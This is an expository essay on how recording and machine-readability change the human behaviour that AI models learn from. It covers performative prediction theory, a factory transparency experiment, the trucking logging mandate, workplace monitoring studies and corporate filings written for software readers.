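# How making work legible to machines changes the human behaviour AI learns from

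## How recorded work becomes training data, and where it can change on the way

Artificial intelligence systems learn much of what they do from records of human activity, such as typed text, filmed hand movements, transcripts and ratings. Developers feed these records to a model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it imitates or predicts the records well. The model can learn human behaviour only as far as the records show how people behave, and people often behave differently when a machine must be able to read what they do. They follow the manual more closely, explain more, hide a shortcut, or let another program do the writing, and a model may then learn behaviour that the recording caused.

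In an invented example, a technician in a hospital boiler room frees a stuck valve and leaves a note for the night shift: "Boiler 2 valve sticking again. Freed it. Watch it tonight." The colleague who reads it knows which valve to watch. Then the maintenance contractor decides that it wants notes that software can search and learn from. This demand is the first of five links in a chain. The second is a change in behaviour: the technician, who now expects a reader outside the boiler room, writes "Boiler 2 inlet valve sticking again. Freed it manually. Watch it tonight." The third is the record, which holds the words, a time and a job code, but not how the valve sounded. The fourth is training, in which the contractor fits a model to about a hundred thousand such notes. The fifth is the model's use in the boiler room, where it drafts a suggested note whenever someone closes a job. Technicians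 who see the drafts change how they write again. If their new notes train the next model, the chain becomes a feedback loop.

The two extra words and the response to the drafts have different causes. A recording effect is a change in behaviour that comes from recording or assessment, whatever the model does, so it would occur even if the contractor never trained one. A model effect comes from the outputs of a model already in use. A contractor may also store notes for years without training on them, or discard the odd ones first, so proof that workers changed what they do does not prove that a model learned the change.

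### The demand, and the form it gives to work

People wanted to read others' work from a distance long before AI. In *Seeing Like a State*, a 1998 book about failed government schemes, the political scientist James C. Scott described how officials imposed a standard grid on local customs that outsiders could not follow, such as land tenure or naming, so that a central office could record and monitor them. He called what the officials gained legibility, which is the degree to which an outsider or a machine can read, compare and process an activity.

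Scott's later essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) gives a small example of how legibility can be useful. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to the next town the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call the same road the Durham Road. Both names work for people who know where they are. But several nearby towns have a Durham Road, so the name is little use to an ambulance dispatcher. On state maps the road is Route 77, which lets the dispatcher send help to the right one. In a reply to Scott, the economist Donald Boudreaux stressed that standardised information lets people work together over long distances.

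Making an activity legible to a computer usually involves datafication, which is turning the activity into recorded data, most often by deciding in advance what counts as an event or a result. Scott's account of forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony shows how much depends on that decision. Foresters defined five size classes of tree, estimated the timber in each, counted the trees in sample plots and calculated a yield for the whole forest. Their tables left out fodder, bark, medicinal roots and most of the wildlife. The foresters then planted new forests to fit the tables, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. Yields were good for nearly a century, until the soil, which the old undergrowth had fed, was exhausted. The case shows that measured results can stay good for decades while something unmeasured deteriorates. It isn't evidence of how recording affects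 people, because trees don't respond to being counted.

Scott thought large firms simplify as states do, except that firms' simplifications must be profitable, and many firms now expect them to be. In *Everything is Recorded Now*, Haber (2026), an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), compared an AI system to a new employee. New employees learn about a company less from its wiki than from sitting in meetings, where people argue, handle exceptions and reveal what they expect of each other. Language models can turn that talk into something "structured, searchable, and queryable", which is datafication of speech. Haber expected this to give individual workers better help and executives better oversight, because executives could send an AI to meetings they cannot attend. He predicted that companies would soon record by default and exempt only designated meetings, and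 he conceded that people would game the exemptions.

The essay contains no measurements, and its author invests in the field, so it is good evidence of what firms are hearing but weak evidence that recording is worthwhile. Haber placed the highest value on unguarded speech, such as an offhand remark that changes a product plan. But he also reassured readers that professionals already write every email as if it might become public, and that recorded meetings only extend this habit to conversation. If the habit does extend, offhand remarks will be the first thing people stop making. A recorded meeting also doesn't necessarily become training data. An assistant can look up a transcript to answer a question without changing its parameters, though some firms do train on what they capture, as Meta has with office computer work.

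### What people do once they know

Under the Directory in the 1790s, France began taxing houses by the number of their windows and doors. An assessor could count the openings from the street and estimate the size of the house without going in. According to Scott's essay, because each opening added to the tax, peasants built and altered their houses to have as few as possible, and rural health suffered for more than a century. The treasury made up the lost revenue by raising the rate.

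Two well-known laws generalise from cases like this one. The British economist Charles Goodhart made his observation about monetary policy in 1975, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the paper's example, a family learns that a model predicts a student's success partly from the number of books at home, and buys books. The count goes up and its connection with learning weakens. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, also covers damage to the activity being measured. The more heavily decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more they invite corruption of both the indicator and the process it is meant to monitor. When schools' futures depend on test scores, teachers drill students for the test,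 which makes the lessons worse and the scores less informative. Goodhart's law is therefore a concern for a model trained on the scores, while both laws are a concern for a model trained on the lessons.

Before the 2007–08 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies published the models they used to grade packages of loans and let banks download them. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* describes how banks responded by searching for the highest-yielding package that would still earn a high grade, which came close to searching for the riskiest one. Securities built from weak borrowers' mortgages then defaulted at around a hundred times the rates one agency had assumed in 2006. Those assumptions had been defensible on past data, but they failed in part because people could read them and design securities to fit them.

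Gaming of this kind means acting to improve a measured score without improving what the score stands for. If the contractor ranked technicians by the number of repairs they log, a technician could log one stuck valve as three repairs. But the record can also change when nobody is chasing a score. The manual might require a shutdown before anyone touches the valve, while experienced technicians tap it loose with the boiler running. When their work is recorded, they may follow the manual instead. A model trained on that record would learn the method in the manual, which the contractor already had.

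Teaching means acting differently to show a learner what to do. A technician who expects a model to learn from the job might name each part, repeat a step slowly or explain why the valve sticks. This is a form of legibility work, the extra effort a person makes so that an AI system can interpret what they are doing. It departs from ordinary practice, but may well give the model better training material.

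Others withhold behaviour from the record by pausing, hiding, refusing or spoiling the recording. States faced withholding long before software firms did. In 1427 Florence tried to list the names, wealth and land of everyone under its rule, but the attempt failed, which Scott attributed largely to foot-dragging and resistance by the people being listed. Withholding is awkward for a developer because the record doesn't show that anything is missing. If every technician pauses the recorder before tapping the valve, the remaining footage will suggest that nobody taps it.

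Delegation means letting an AI produce what is then recorded as a person's own work or judgement. When a technician accepts the suggested note without reading it, the next model learns from its predecessor's output, labelled as human work. People can also delegate the ratings they give for training reward models, which score outputs to train another model. In practice people mix these responses. A technician can follow the manual on camera, let the software write up the job and share the trick with the hammer only with a trusted colleague.

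### Different from what?

All of this assumes that recorded behaviour departs from some neutral behaviour. A sociologist might object that none exists, because people always act for some audience, whether or not a machine is recording them. The technician wrote the ten-word note for a particular colleague, perhaps with the foreman in mind, in a style picked up from whoever trained them.

The objection is right about neutral behaviour, but we can define distortion in training data without it. Baseline behaviour is what people would do in the situation where the model will be used if their work didn't have to be machine-readable. Distortion is a difference between recorded and baseline behaviour that matters for what the model is meant to learn, so the same record can be distorted for one purpose but not another. If the contractor wants a model that writes to the night shift, the baseline is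 the ten-word note, and two more words matter only if they slow the reader down or make the warning easier to miss. If it wants a model that writes for an insurer's inspector, technicians would spell out the valve and the method anyway, so the twelve-word note may be closer to the baseline.

This answer means that a firm cannot say whether its data are distorted until it has decided what its model is for, and that it must judge the data again if it changes its mind. The answer is also hard to apply, because somebody has to observe baseline behaviour for comparison, and observation may disturb that behaviour. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing people who know about a recording with people who do not, or by using traces that someone collected for another reason. None of these comparisons is perfect, but they only need to be closer than the training data to the conditions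 in which the model will be used.

### Models that change what they predict

The theory behind the fifth link, where the model returns to the workplace, concerns performativity, the way a description, measure or prediction changes the thing it describes. The term comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who used "performative" more narrowly in a 1956 BBC talk, for utterances that do something instead of reporting something, such as "I do" at a wedding. The French sociologist Michel Callon later applied the idea to economics. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) summarises his view that accounting, marketing and academic economics all help to shape the economy, so economists are not observing an independent object.

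MacKenzie's case is the Black–Scholes model, a formula for pricing options. (A call option is the right to buy a share at a set price up to a set date.) When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, an early user of the model found that prices there were 30 to 40 per cent higher than the model gave. After calling one of its inventors, he concluded that the options were overpriced and sold them. Other traders bought printed sheets of the model's prices and traded on the discrepancies. Prices fell towards the formula, and the model went from describing the market poorly to describing it well. The fit worsened again after the crash of October 1987 and has not recovered. MacKenzie and Bamford caution that the new exchange brought in competition at the same time as the model, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in prices each caused. The same problem arises whenever a firm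 introduces an AI system together with new software, rules or managers.

MacKenzie also distinguished degrees of performativity, which *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) lists. Performativity is generic when people use a model at all, effective when using it changes what they do, and Barnesian, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, when that change makes the world more like the model. Showing technicians a draft is generic performativity. It is effective if their notes change, and Barnesian only if the notes become more like the drafts.

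Acting on a prediction can change the outcome it was meant to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. In the first, a model flags a patient as likely to return soon after discharge, staff arrange extra care, and the patient stays well, so the prediction negates itself. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. That prediction may have fulfilled itself, and it will be recorded as correct in the hospital's data. No one manipulated anything in either case. Kehrenberg and colleagues make the same point about navigation software, which can send so many drivers down the fastest road that it becomes slow. They conclude that performativity is broader than Goodhart's law.

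Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this circle into mathematics. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed probability distribution. They replaced it with a distribution that depends on the model. Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. Let the loss ℓ(z; θ) measure the model's error on a single data point z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

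PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Since θ appears twice, there are two ways to lower the risk, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call learning and steering in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*. Learning means fitting the model better to current behaviour, and steering means changing behaviour so that it is easier to predict.

The theory therefore has two notions of a good model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it induces, so retraining on those data produces the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, meaning the lowest average error when each model is judged on the data it would itself induce. The 2020 paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin. Suppose a feature raises the chance of heads from 50 to 70 per cent, and the model's forecast raises it further, by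 one tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. The stable forecast is about 72.2 per cent, which matches how often heads then come up. The optimal forecast is 75 per cent. Heads then come up only 72.5 per cent of the time, but the average error is lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A system may therefore achieve the lowest possible error by making people more predictable.

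In practice, firms rarely search for the optimum and instead retrain, repeatedly collecting new data, fitting a new model and deploying it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges under certain conditions. First, the distribution map must be ε-sensitive, meaning that a change of size d in the parameters moves the data distribution by at most ε times d. This movement is measured by the "earth mover's distance", the average distance one would have to shift probability to turn the old distribution into the new. Second, the loss must curve upwards with a strength of at least γ, which keeps the best model well defined. Third, the slope of the loss must not change faster than a rate β as the data or the parameters change. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any start, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ.

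Without these conditions, retraining can fail to settle. In one of the paper's examples, people do the opposite of what the model predicts as soon as its prediction crosses one half, so retraining flips between 0 and 1 for ever. The theorem also assumes that the population has no memory, so the same model always produces the same data, however long people have lived with it. The paper has no evidence of how strongly real people respond. Its credit-scoring simulation starts from real financial data, but the authors made up the applicants' reactions.

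### A note that grows from 10 words to 24

The boiler-room notes can illustrate the theory with invented numbers. Without a recording, a note averages 10 words. Recording adds 2 words, and once the model starts drafting suggested notes, each word in its draft adds half a word to what the technician writes. If the draft has θ words, the average recorded note therefore has 10 + 2 + 0.5θ words. The model tries to minimize the squared error in predicting note length, so its best prediction is this average.

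The first model learns from notes that technicians wrote before they saw any drafts, so its drafts have 12 words. Technicians respond with notes of 12 + 6 = 18 words, and the second model learns from those.

| Model | Words in its draft | Words in the notes people then write |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 18 |
| Second | 18 | 21 |
| Third | 21 | 22.5 |
| Fourth | 22.5 | 23.25 |
| Stable point | 24 | 24 |

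Each round of retraining halves the distance to the final value, where the draft matches the notes. At that point θ = 12 + 0.5θ, so θ = (10 + 2) / (1 − 0.5) = 24. The theorem predicts that retraining will settle because the sensitivity ε is 0.5, which is less than γ/β, and γ/β is 1 for squared error.

At 24 words the model is right on average. The contractor can collect fresh notes, test the model on them and find no bias, although the night shift needed 10. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at such a point never contradict the model. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasts defeat themselves by changing what people do. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that some published forecast will still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. Perdomo (2025),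 in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate predictions can always be found efficiently, however they influence the data, but also showed that they are often undesirable.

Of the 14 surplus words, 2 come directly from the recording and 12 from the drafts. The loop also doubles the recording effect, because without the 2 words added at the start, the notes would have settled at 10 / 0.5 = 20 words, 4 fewer than they did. The final length depends heavily on how strongly technicians respond to the drafts. If each drafted word added 0.9 words, the notes would settle at 120. If it added a full word, they would grow by 12 words every round without settling. If the drafts annoyed technicians into cutting half a word for each word suggested, the notes would settle at 8 words, below the baseline.

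*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, a newer paper by Hardt (2026), examines what happens under strong influence. He splits an outcome into a part that does not depend on the model, the stable signal, and a part that does. In his simplest case, the stable point is the signal divided by one minus the feedback, the same form as 12 / (1 − 0.5). He proves that a suitable penalty on large predictions makes retraining converge however strong a positive feedback is. If each drafted word added 1.5 words to what technicians write, a penalty of the right size could still let the drafts settle at 24 words, though technicians would then be writing 48. The absolute numbers would be wrong, but the drafts would still correctly rank which tasks need longer notes.

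Even the ranking can change if the model influences some tasks more than others. Suppose valve notes start at 12 words and pump notes at 15, and each drafted word adds 0.5 words to a valve note but only 0.2 to a pump note. Valve notes then settle at 24 words and pump notes at 18.75, which reverses their order.

Hardt extends the argument to language models that train on a mixture of human text and text from earlier models. If 30 per cent of the data in every round are fresh human text, the distance to the human source shrinks by 30 per cent each round, to about a sixth of its original size after five. It shrinks more slowly if the developer also keeps all the old generated text. This should reassure anyone who fears that models will degrade by training on their own output, provided that people actually wrote the text counted as fresh. Delegation undermines that condition, because if technicians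 accept half of the drafts unread and the contractor files those notes as human, the real share of fresh text is 15 per cent, not 30.

The most useful result for the boiler room is Hardt's, which shows that a developer can measure the feedback from three successive models if the response is constant. The drafts went from 12 words to 18 to 21. The second increase is half the first, so the feedback is 0.5 and the stable signal is 18 − 0.5 × 12 = 12 words. But that is the length of a recorded note, and a note to the night shift was 10 words. The 2020 framework can't recover the 10 either. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework has no case in which nobody deploys a model, and adding that case would still give only the 12. To find the 10, the contractor would need notes that technicians wrote for each other with no machine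 in mind.

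## A phone factory where workers hid their better methods

Ordinary work is easiest to observe when the workers think the observer is a colleague. Ethan Bernstein of Harvard University relied on this to study a mobile phone factory in southern China, and reported the results in *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012). The study is evidence about the second and third links of the chain, the change in behaviour and the record. Nobody trained an AI on the factory's work, so anything the study implies about a model is an inference.

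The factory employed 14,000 people and could make two million devices a week, about one in every 25 mobile phones sold worldwide. Its managers wanted to see everything. They had a clear view across production floors as long as football fields, and hat colours marked each person's role. Whiteboards at the ends of the lines showed hourly output, and a chart at each station showed the official method. Managers and customers could also follow production figures by computer in real time.

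Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary recruits, and only three senior managers knew who they were. For eleven working days the students lived in the dormitories, assembled phones for up to twelve hours a day and dictated their observations during breaks. Together they collected about 800 hours of observation. Bernstein, who would have stood out, spent most of the eleven days in an office on another floor.

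### Two ways to do the same job

Experienced workers taught the students quicker ways to do many tasks, but warned them not to use these when a manager or customer came past. One task was to fit circuit boards with small covers that carried bar-code stickers. Under the official method, a worker peeled off one sticker, attached a cover to a board, repeated this until the board was finished, then put it back on its rack. When the rack was full, the worker took every board out to scan it. The workers instead scanned the stickers while they were lined up on the roll, stuck them on a whole tray of covers and then fitted the covers to the boards. They handled each board once instead of twice, and one student estimated that the stickers went on at least four times faster.

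Some workers cut the fingertips off their protective gloves to handle small parts, and wore intact ones when a customer visited. On one section of a line, a student counted 17 people at 13 stations, although the rules allowed one person per station. When an important visitor was due, a supervisor's assistant led the surplus workers to a rest area.

Junior supervisors helped workers hide their methods by acting as lookouts. The open floor made this easier, since everyone could spot a manager's hat from far away. The workers also controlled part of the written record. On one line, the whiteboard showed exactly the target of 240 units for every hour because the person who filled it in wrote that number without looking at the computer screen. Actual output varied during the shift, but the line usually met its target by the end, and uneven figures on the board would have brought managers over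 to complain.

Workers left the suggestion boxes empty, even though they earned a flat rate per shift and so had no bonus to protect and no piece rate that managers might cut. When the students asked why they hid methods that helped the factory, workers said that managers did not understand the job and that explaining it to them took too much effort. A worker who repeated a task 2,400 times a shift could tell that a trick worked, but had no data to convince an engineer. If anything went wrong, managers would blame the departure from the chart.

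Bernstein noticed that lines slowed down under active supervision and called this a reverse Hawthorne effect. In the ordinary Hawthorne effect, named after an American factory where researchers worked in the 1920s, people perform better because they know someone is studying them. The students' accounts explain the slowdown well but don't show how large it was.

### Curtains around two lines

Bernstein returned ten months later to run an experiment, and at first planned to make the lines more visible. Engineers hung a curtain to separate a test line from the ordinary line beside it. Once it was up, a worker remarked that people could produce much more if curtains closed off the whole line, so Bernstein tested that idea instead.

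By then the largest product was a USB data card. About 16 lines made nearly identical cards in a day shift and a night shift, for a total of 32 line-shifts. Bernstein picked two lines (four line-shifts) at random and surrounded them with curtains from late June to the end of November 2009, leaving the other 28 line-shifts open. The curtains hid how people worked, but the factory's computers still counted defect-free units per hour on every line.

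| Shift | Curtained lines, before | Curtained lines, after | Open lines, before | Open lines, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 216.0 | 240.0 | 219.1 | 218.2 |
| Day | 220.1 | 233.1 | 219.2 | 215.4 |
| Night | 211.7 | 246.9 | 218.9 | 220.9 |

Output rose by 24 units an hour on the curtained lines and fell by almost one on the open lines. The difference, 24.9 units, is a gain of about 11.5 per cent. Bernstein describes the improvement as up to 10–15 per cent after the first week and says the lead lasted for the rest of the five months.

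The size of the gain is less certain. When Bernstein allowed for lasting differences between individual lines, the estimated gain was 15 to 17 units, or 7 to 8 per cent. A stricter check, which compared each line's average output before the curtains with its average after, gave 21 units, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a few units to about 40. Only two physical lines had curtains, and Bernstein couldn't take the curtains down to see whether output fell again because it was the factory's busy season.

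The gain was about twice as large at night, even though night workers believed that the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing. That makes it less likely that the gain was a Hawthorne effect, in which workers tried harder because the curtains made them feel special. This check isn't perfect, because crews swapped shifts roughly every month, so each crew also worked days behind the curtain.

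In interviews, workers attributed the gain in roughly equal parts to quick adjustments when something went wrong, experiments with untried ideas, and fewer interruptions because they no longer had to hide. The gain therefore does not measure how much better the hidden methods were. People had been waiting to try some of the ideas, but others were new. On the first day, for instance, a supervisor asked workers to copy down the English error messages that they could not read. A manager translated them, and the workers could then fix simple faults without waiting for an engineer. Observation had discouraged people from developing some methods at all, so even a complete recording of the open line could not have contained them.

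Suppose a company had filmed the open line during inspections to train a robot. A model could have learned the method on the chart perfectly and missed the quicker one. That would be a distortion only if the company wanted the quicker method, and the approved one may have had advantages that hourly output doesn't measure, such as fewer faults after sale.

Bernstein's result is harder to apply to permanent cameras, like those in some Indian factories. The workers in his study performed for people who could reprimand them and who soon moved on. A worker who has to meet a quota on camera may find the official method too slow to keep up all day and use the shortcut on film. A developer could also compare the film with the output figures. If the line makes more units than the filmed method allows, somebody is probably working differently off camera.

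### Truck drivers who kept to their hours

The factory workers used the official method only while the visitor was there. American truck drivers, by contrast, appear to have changed how they actually drove after the government required electronic records of their hours.

Federal rules limit truckers' hours to reduce fatigue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020), a driver could work up to 14 hours a day, driving for up to 11 of them, and then had to take at least 10 hours off. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which they could easily falsify. From 18 December 2017, the government required electronic logging devices in nearly all large trucks. It had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

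In *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (2021), Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested whether this happened, using data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Many large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so eight of them served as a comparison group for the small firms that the mandate forced to change. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, violations of the hours rules fell by 43 per cent among carriers with a single truck, but their violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely, rose by 26 per cent.

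*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* in the trade magazine MH&L News gives more detail on the three researchers' early results. Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional hours violation in 10.6 per cent of their checks on independent owner-operators. This fell to 8.0 per cent under light enforcement and to 6.0 per cent once penalties increased in April 2018. Owner-operators' unsafe-driving violations rose from 248 a week to 356 a week compared with the same months of 2017, a 43 per cent increase without the later paper's adjustments. The increase was 18.6 per cent for carriers with two to six trucks and 6.5 per cent for large carriers.

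Most of these drivers earn more when they deliver more. Before the mandate, a driver who was running late could drive for an extra hour and falsify the log. With an electronic log, the driver has to hurry to cover the same distance. Scott and colleagues call this offence displacement, a term from criminology for wrongdoing that moves elsewhere when its usual route is blocked. It differs a little from the usual examples of Goodhart's law, because the logged hours probably became more accurate even though they became a poorer guide to safety.

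The evidence on crashes is weaker than the evidence on violations. Owner-operators had 11.6 per cent more accidents a week than in the same period of 2017, while large carriers had slightly fewer, but small firms might have been driving more miles. After adjusting for freight volumes and the number of carriers, the researchers concluded that small carriers' accidents had not fallen relative to large carriers' and might have risen. Elking (2022) also found no reduction in road deaths after the mandate. This evidence suggests that the mandate failed to deliver the promised safety gain in its first months, but doesn't establish that it made roads more dangerous.

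No one trained an AI in the trucking study either. But if a firm trained a scheduling model on the new logs, it might plan future journeys based on how long they take when drivers rush. Checking for false entries would not reveal this problem, because the logs would be accurate. Some entries are also false. The journalist Eric Miller (2024) reported that a driver in a fatal 2022 crash in Virginia had falsified electronic records to exceed the 11-hour limit.

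### What electronic monitoring does on average

These two cases may be unusual, but researchers have studied monitoring in many other workplaces. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 samples from 63 studies. They reported correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The correlation between electronic monitoring and performance was −0.01, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.03. The researchers had expected a positive correlation, as an earlier meta-analysis by Backhaus had found. Monitored employees had slightly more stress (a correlation of 0.11), slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and slightly more counterproductive behaviour (0.09), such as wasting time or the employer's resources, although employers often introduce monitoring to prevent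 such behaviour.

In a newer review, *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, König (2024) similarly judged the overall effect on performance to be neutral, and told Scientific American that monitoring "isn't going to matter as much as employers assume". Employers seem to disagree, since the magazine expected the global market for monitoring technology to exceed $4 billion in 2026.

The average is near zero, but Siegel and colleagues found real variation between studies, which suggests that monitoring helps performance in some settings and harms it in others. They cite an earlier review by Ravid and others, who stressed that the effects of monitoring depend on how employers use it. Where the monitoring system also gave workers feedback, for example, its correlation with stress was 0.27 instead of 0.11. Many of the field studies come from call centres, where the work was already highly standardised,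 and some laboratory tasks lasted only minutes.

These averages do not contradict the curtain experiment either. The meta-analysis excluded observation by people without electronic tools, while the factory's computers counted output on both sides of the curtain. The averages do rule out a general expectation that monitoring lowers output by a tenth. Bernstein did not predict that, and cited research by Mas and Moretti on supermarket cashiers, who became more productive when a more productive colleague could see them.

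The meta-analysis also averages performance, which is the wrong measure for someone who wants training data. A worker might give up a fast method when monitoring starts, but concentrate harder and produce as much as before. A study of output would count that worker as unaffected, but a model trained on the recorded movements would learn the new method instead of the fast one. The meta-analysis doesn't measure method, so how often monitoring changes workers' methods is still unknown.

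### Rearranging work before the record begins

Sometimes an employer has to reorganise work before a computer can record it. In 1993 the information scholar Philip Agre called this capture. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) summarises its five phases. Someone first divides an activity into basic units, then defines how those units may follow each other, in what Agre called a grammar of action. Managers get people to work that way, install the means to record them, and finally analyse the records and adjust the scheme. Whoever writes the grammar may mistake the prescribed procedure for what people do in practice, as a manager would have done by taking the factory's charts as descriptions of the work.

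If people change how they work in the third phase and the recording starts in the fourth, even the earliest records show the changed behaviour. Comparing the first month's data with the twelfth's would therefore not reveal the recording effect.

When employees adapt to one kind of record, their employer may then need another. Some employers use entry-card taps to count office visits, and some employees responded by "coffee badging", which means tapping in, staying briefly and leaving. Amazon then required a visit to last at least two hours. To enforce such a rule, an employer also needs to know when people leave.

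Chappidi and colleagues apply the idea to the records that organisations keep so that others can hold them to account for their algorithms. They argue that keeping these records changes the organisation as well as documenting it, and they surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use such systems. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. Twenty-two said that employees had changed their behaviour, often by becoming more careful or thorough, and 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping.

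The survey supports the claim that record-keeping changes organisations, though it rests on what respondents recruited online remembered and chose to report. Its support for the claim about legal duties is weaker, because only 31 per cent of respondents said their organisation kept records for legal or regulatory compliance, while 74 per cent mentioned monitoring or improving the system's performance. The survey had no question about whether anybody later trained a model on the records. One respondent had seen people alter large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and change it back after the audit. A developer who trained a model on data copied during the audit would have used the altered version.

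## Company reports written for machine readers

Companies whose shares trade on American exchanges must file an annual report, the 10-K, and shorter quarterly reports, the 10-Qs, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator. Anyone can download these reports from the SEC's EDGAR website, and hedge funds and banks now use software to read them. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) asked whether companies write differently as a result. Their study covers the first three links of the chain (the machine reader, the change in writing and the filed text) but not the use of that text to train a model.

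Nobody keeps a list of who reads filings with software, so the researchers counted downloads. They used EDGAR's log of every request and the internet address it came from, which the SEC published for the years up to June 2017. They classed an address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in one day. They also included requests that the log attributed to web crawlers, and counted only downloads in the first week after a filing appeared. Machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39 to 78 per cent.

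The estimate of how many machine readers a company could expect for its next report is the average number of machine downloads of its filings over the previous four quarters. The estimates cover 324,607 filings from 2004 to 2016. The effects of machine downloads described below are all for a difference of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between filings), which is a nearly sixfold difference in downloads.

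The paper calls its count of machine downloads an upper bound, since a downloaded filing may go unread. Five of the ten investment firms that downloaded the most were hedge funds known for trading by computer, led by Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. But the top 20 firms made only about 2.5 million machine downloads in the whole period, and nearly all the rest of the traffic came from elsewhere. Trading data give the measure some support, because the first trade in the profitable direction came 13 to 22 seconds sooner after filings with many expected machine downloads.

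### Tables that software can find

The paper scores each filing on how easily a program can parse it. The score averages five features: how easily software can separate tables from text, how easily it can extract numbers, how easily it can identify a table's headings and cells, whether the filing contains everything it refers to, and how many of its characters are standard. The restaurant chain Applebee's scored badly in 2005 because one of the tables in its filing lacked the tags that mark where a table begins and ends, and because the filing referred to more than ten outside documents. Bank of Hawaii's 2012 filing had tags for every table, row and cell, although the two filings look much alike in a web browser.

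Filings with more expected machine downloads scored 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations higher. Other downloads, presumably by people, had no relation to the score. Some of the general improvement was compulsory, because between 2009 and 2011 the SEC phased in a rule requiring companies to tag their financial statements. But the average score rose most steeply before 2009, and growth in a company's machine downloads predicted a jump in its score the following year.

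Tagging a table hides nothing and saves every user of the data some work, but the benefits are uneven. After filings that machines downloaded heavily, the gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell a share widened by 14 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), about a fifth of the median gap. Cao and colleagues think dealers were protecting themselves against investors whose software let them understand the news first. Companies can also choose when to write clearly. According to the University of Iowa's *Professor Scott Asay's research unveils formatting tricks in earnings disclosures*, companies with good news used bullet points, informative headlines and readable tables, while those with bad news wrote longer passages under headlines such as "Earnings Report Released".

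### A word list that companies could read too

Investors' software also scores tone, and a simple way to do this is to count negative words. For years researchers took these words from a general psychological dictionary developed at Harvard, but almost three-quarters of its negative words, such as "liability", are usually neutral in finance. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial documents, and it became the leading list for programs that score the tone of company reports. They noted that companies might respond by avoiding negative language, since writers know readers use these documents to value the firm.

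The list's publication gave Cao and colleagues a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some companies more than others. Companies could not consult the list before it existed. If they write for software, those with many machine readers should have begun to avoid its words after 2011, with no similar change for words on the Harvard list. The authors measured negative tone as the number of negative words per 100 words of text, and estimated

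tone = β₁ × (machine downloads × after 2011) + β₂ × machine downloads + other factors.

β₂ is the relation between machine downloads and tone before the list appeared, and β₁ is the change in that relation afterwards. Converted into words, the results for β₁ are:

| Change after 2011, per 10,000 words | Comparing companies in the same industry | Comparing each company with itself over time |
|---|---|---|
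| Loughran–McDonald words | −11 | −9 |
| Harvard words | +2 (could be chance) | +5 |
| Difference | −13 | −14 |

The average filing has about 163 Loughran–McDonald words per 10,000, so the decline is 5 to 7 per cent. This is in addition to a general decline in negative words at all companies. The small rise in Harvard words suggests that some writers swapped a listed word for a synonym. A company might replace "sales declined by 8 per cent" with "sales were 8 per cent below last year's". A person learns the same from both sentences, but a program that counts "declined" finds one fewer negative word in the second.

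Loughran and McDonald had also listed words that suggest lawsuits, uncertainty, and too little or too much confidence. Companies with many machine readers cut back on all of these after 2011, most clearly on the words that suggest lawsuits.

Formatting and tone are therefore different kinds of response. Better tags help regardless of what the software does with the numbers, so they are a recording effect. Avoiding listed words is a form of gaming that helps a company only if readers' software counts those words. That makes it closer to a model effect, although a word list is not a trained model.

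### What else changed around 2011

The comparison between dictionaries rules out some other explanations. If companies had just adopted a more cheerful style, Harvard words should have declined too. But the comparison can't rule out a change in the events that companies had to report. The words that declined most included "restructuring", "termination", "restatement" and "misstatement", which name particular kinds of bad news. American companies were then recovering from the financial crisis, so they may have used these words less because they had fewer such events to report.

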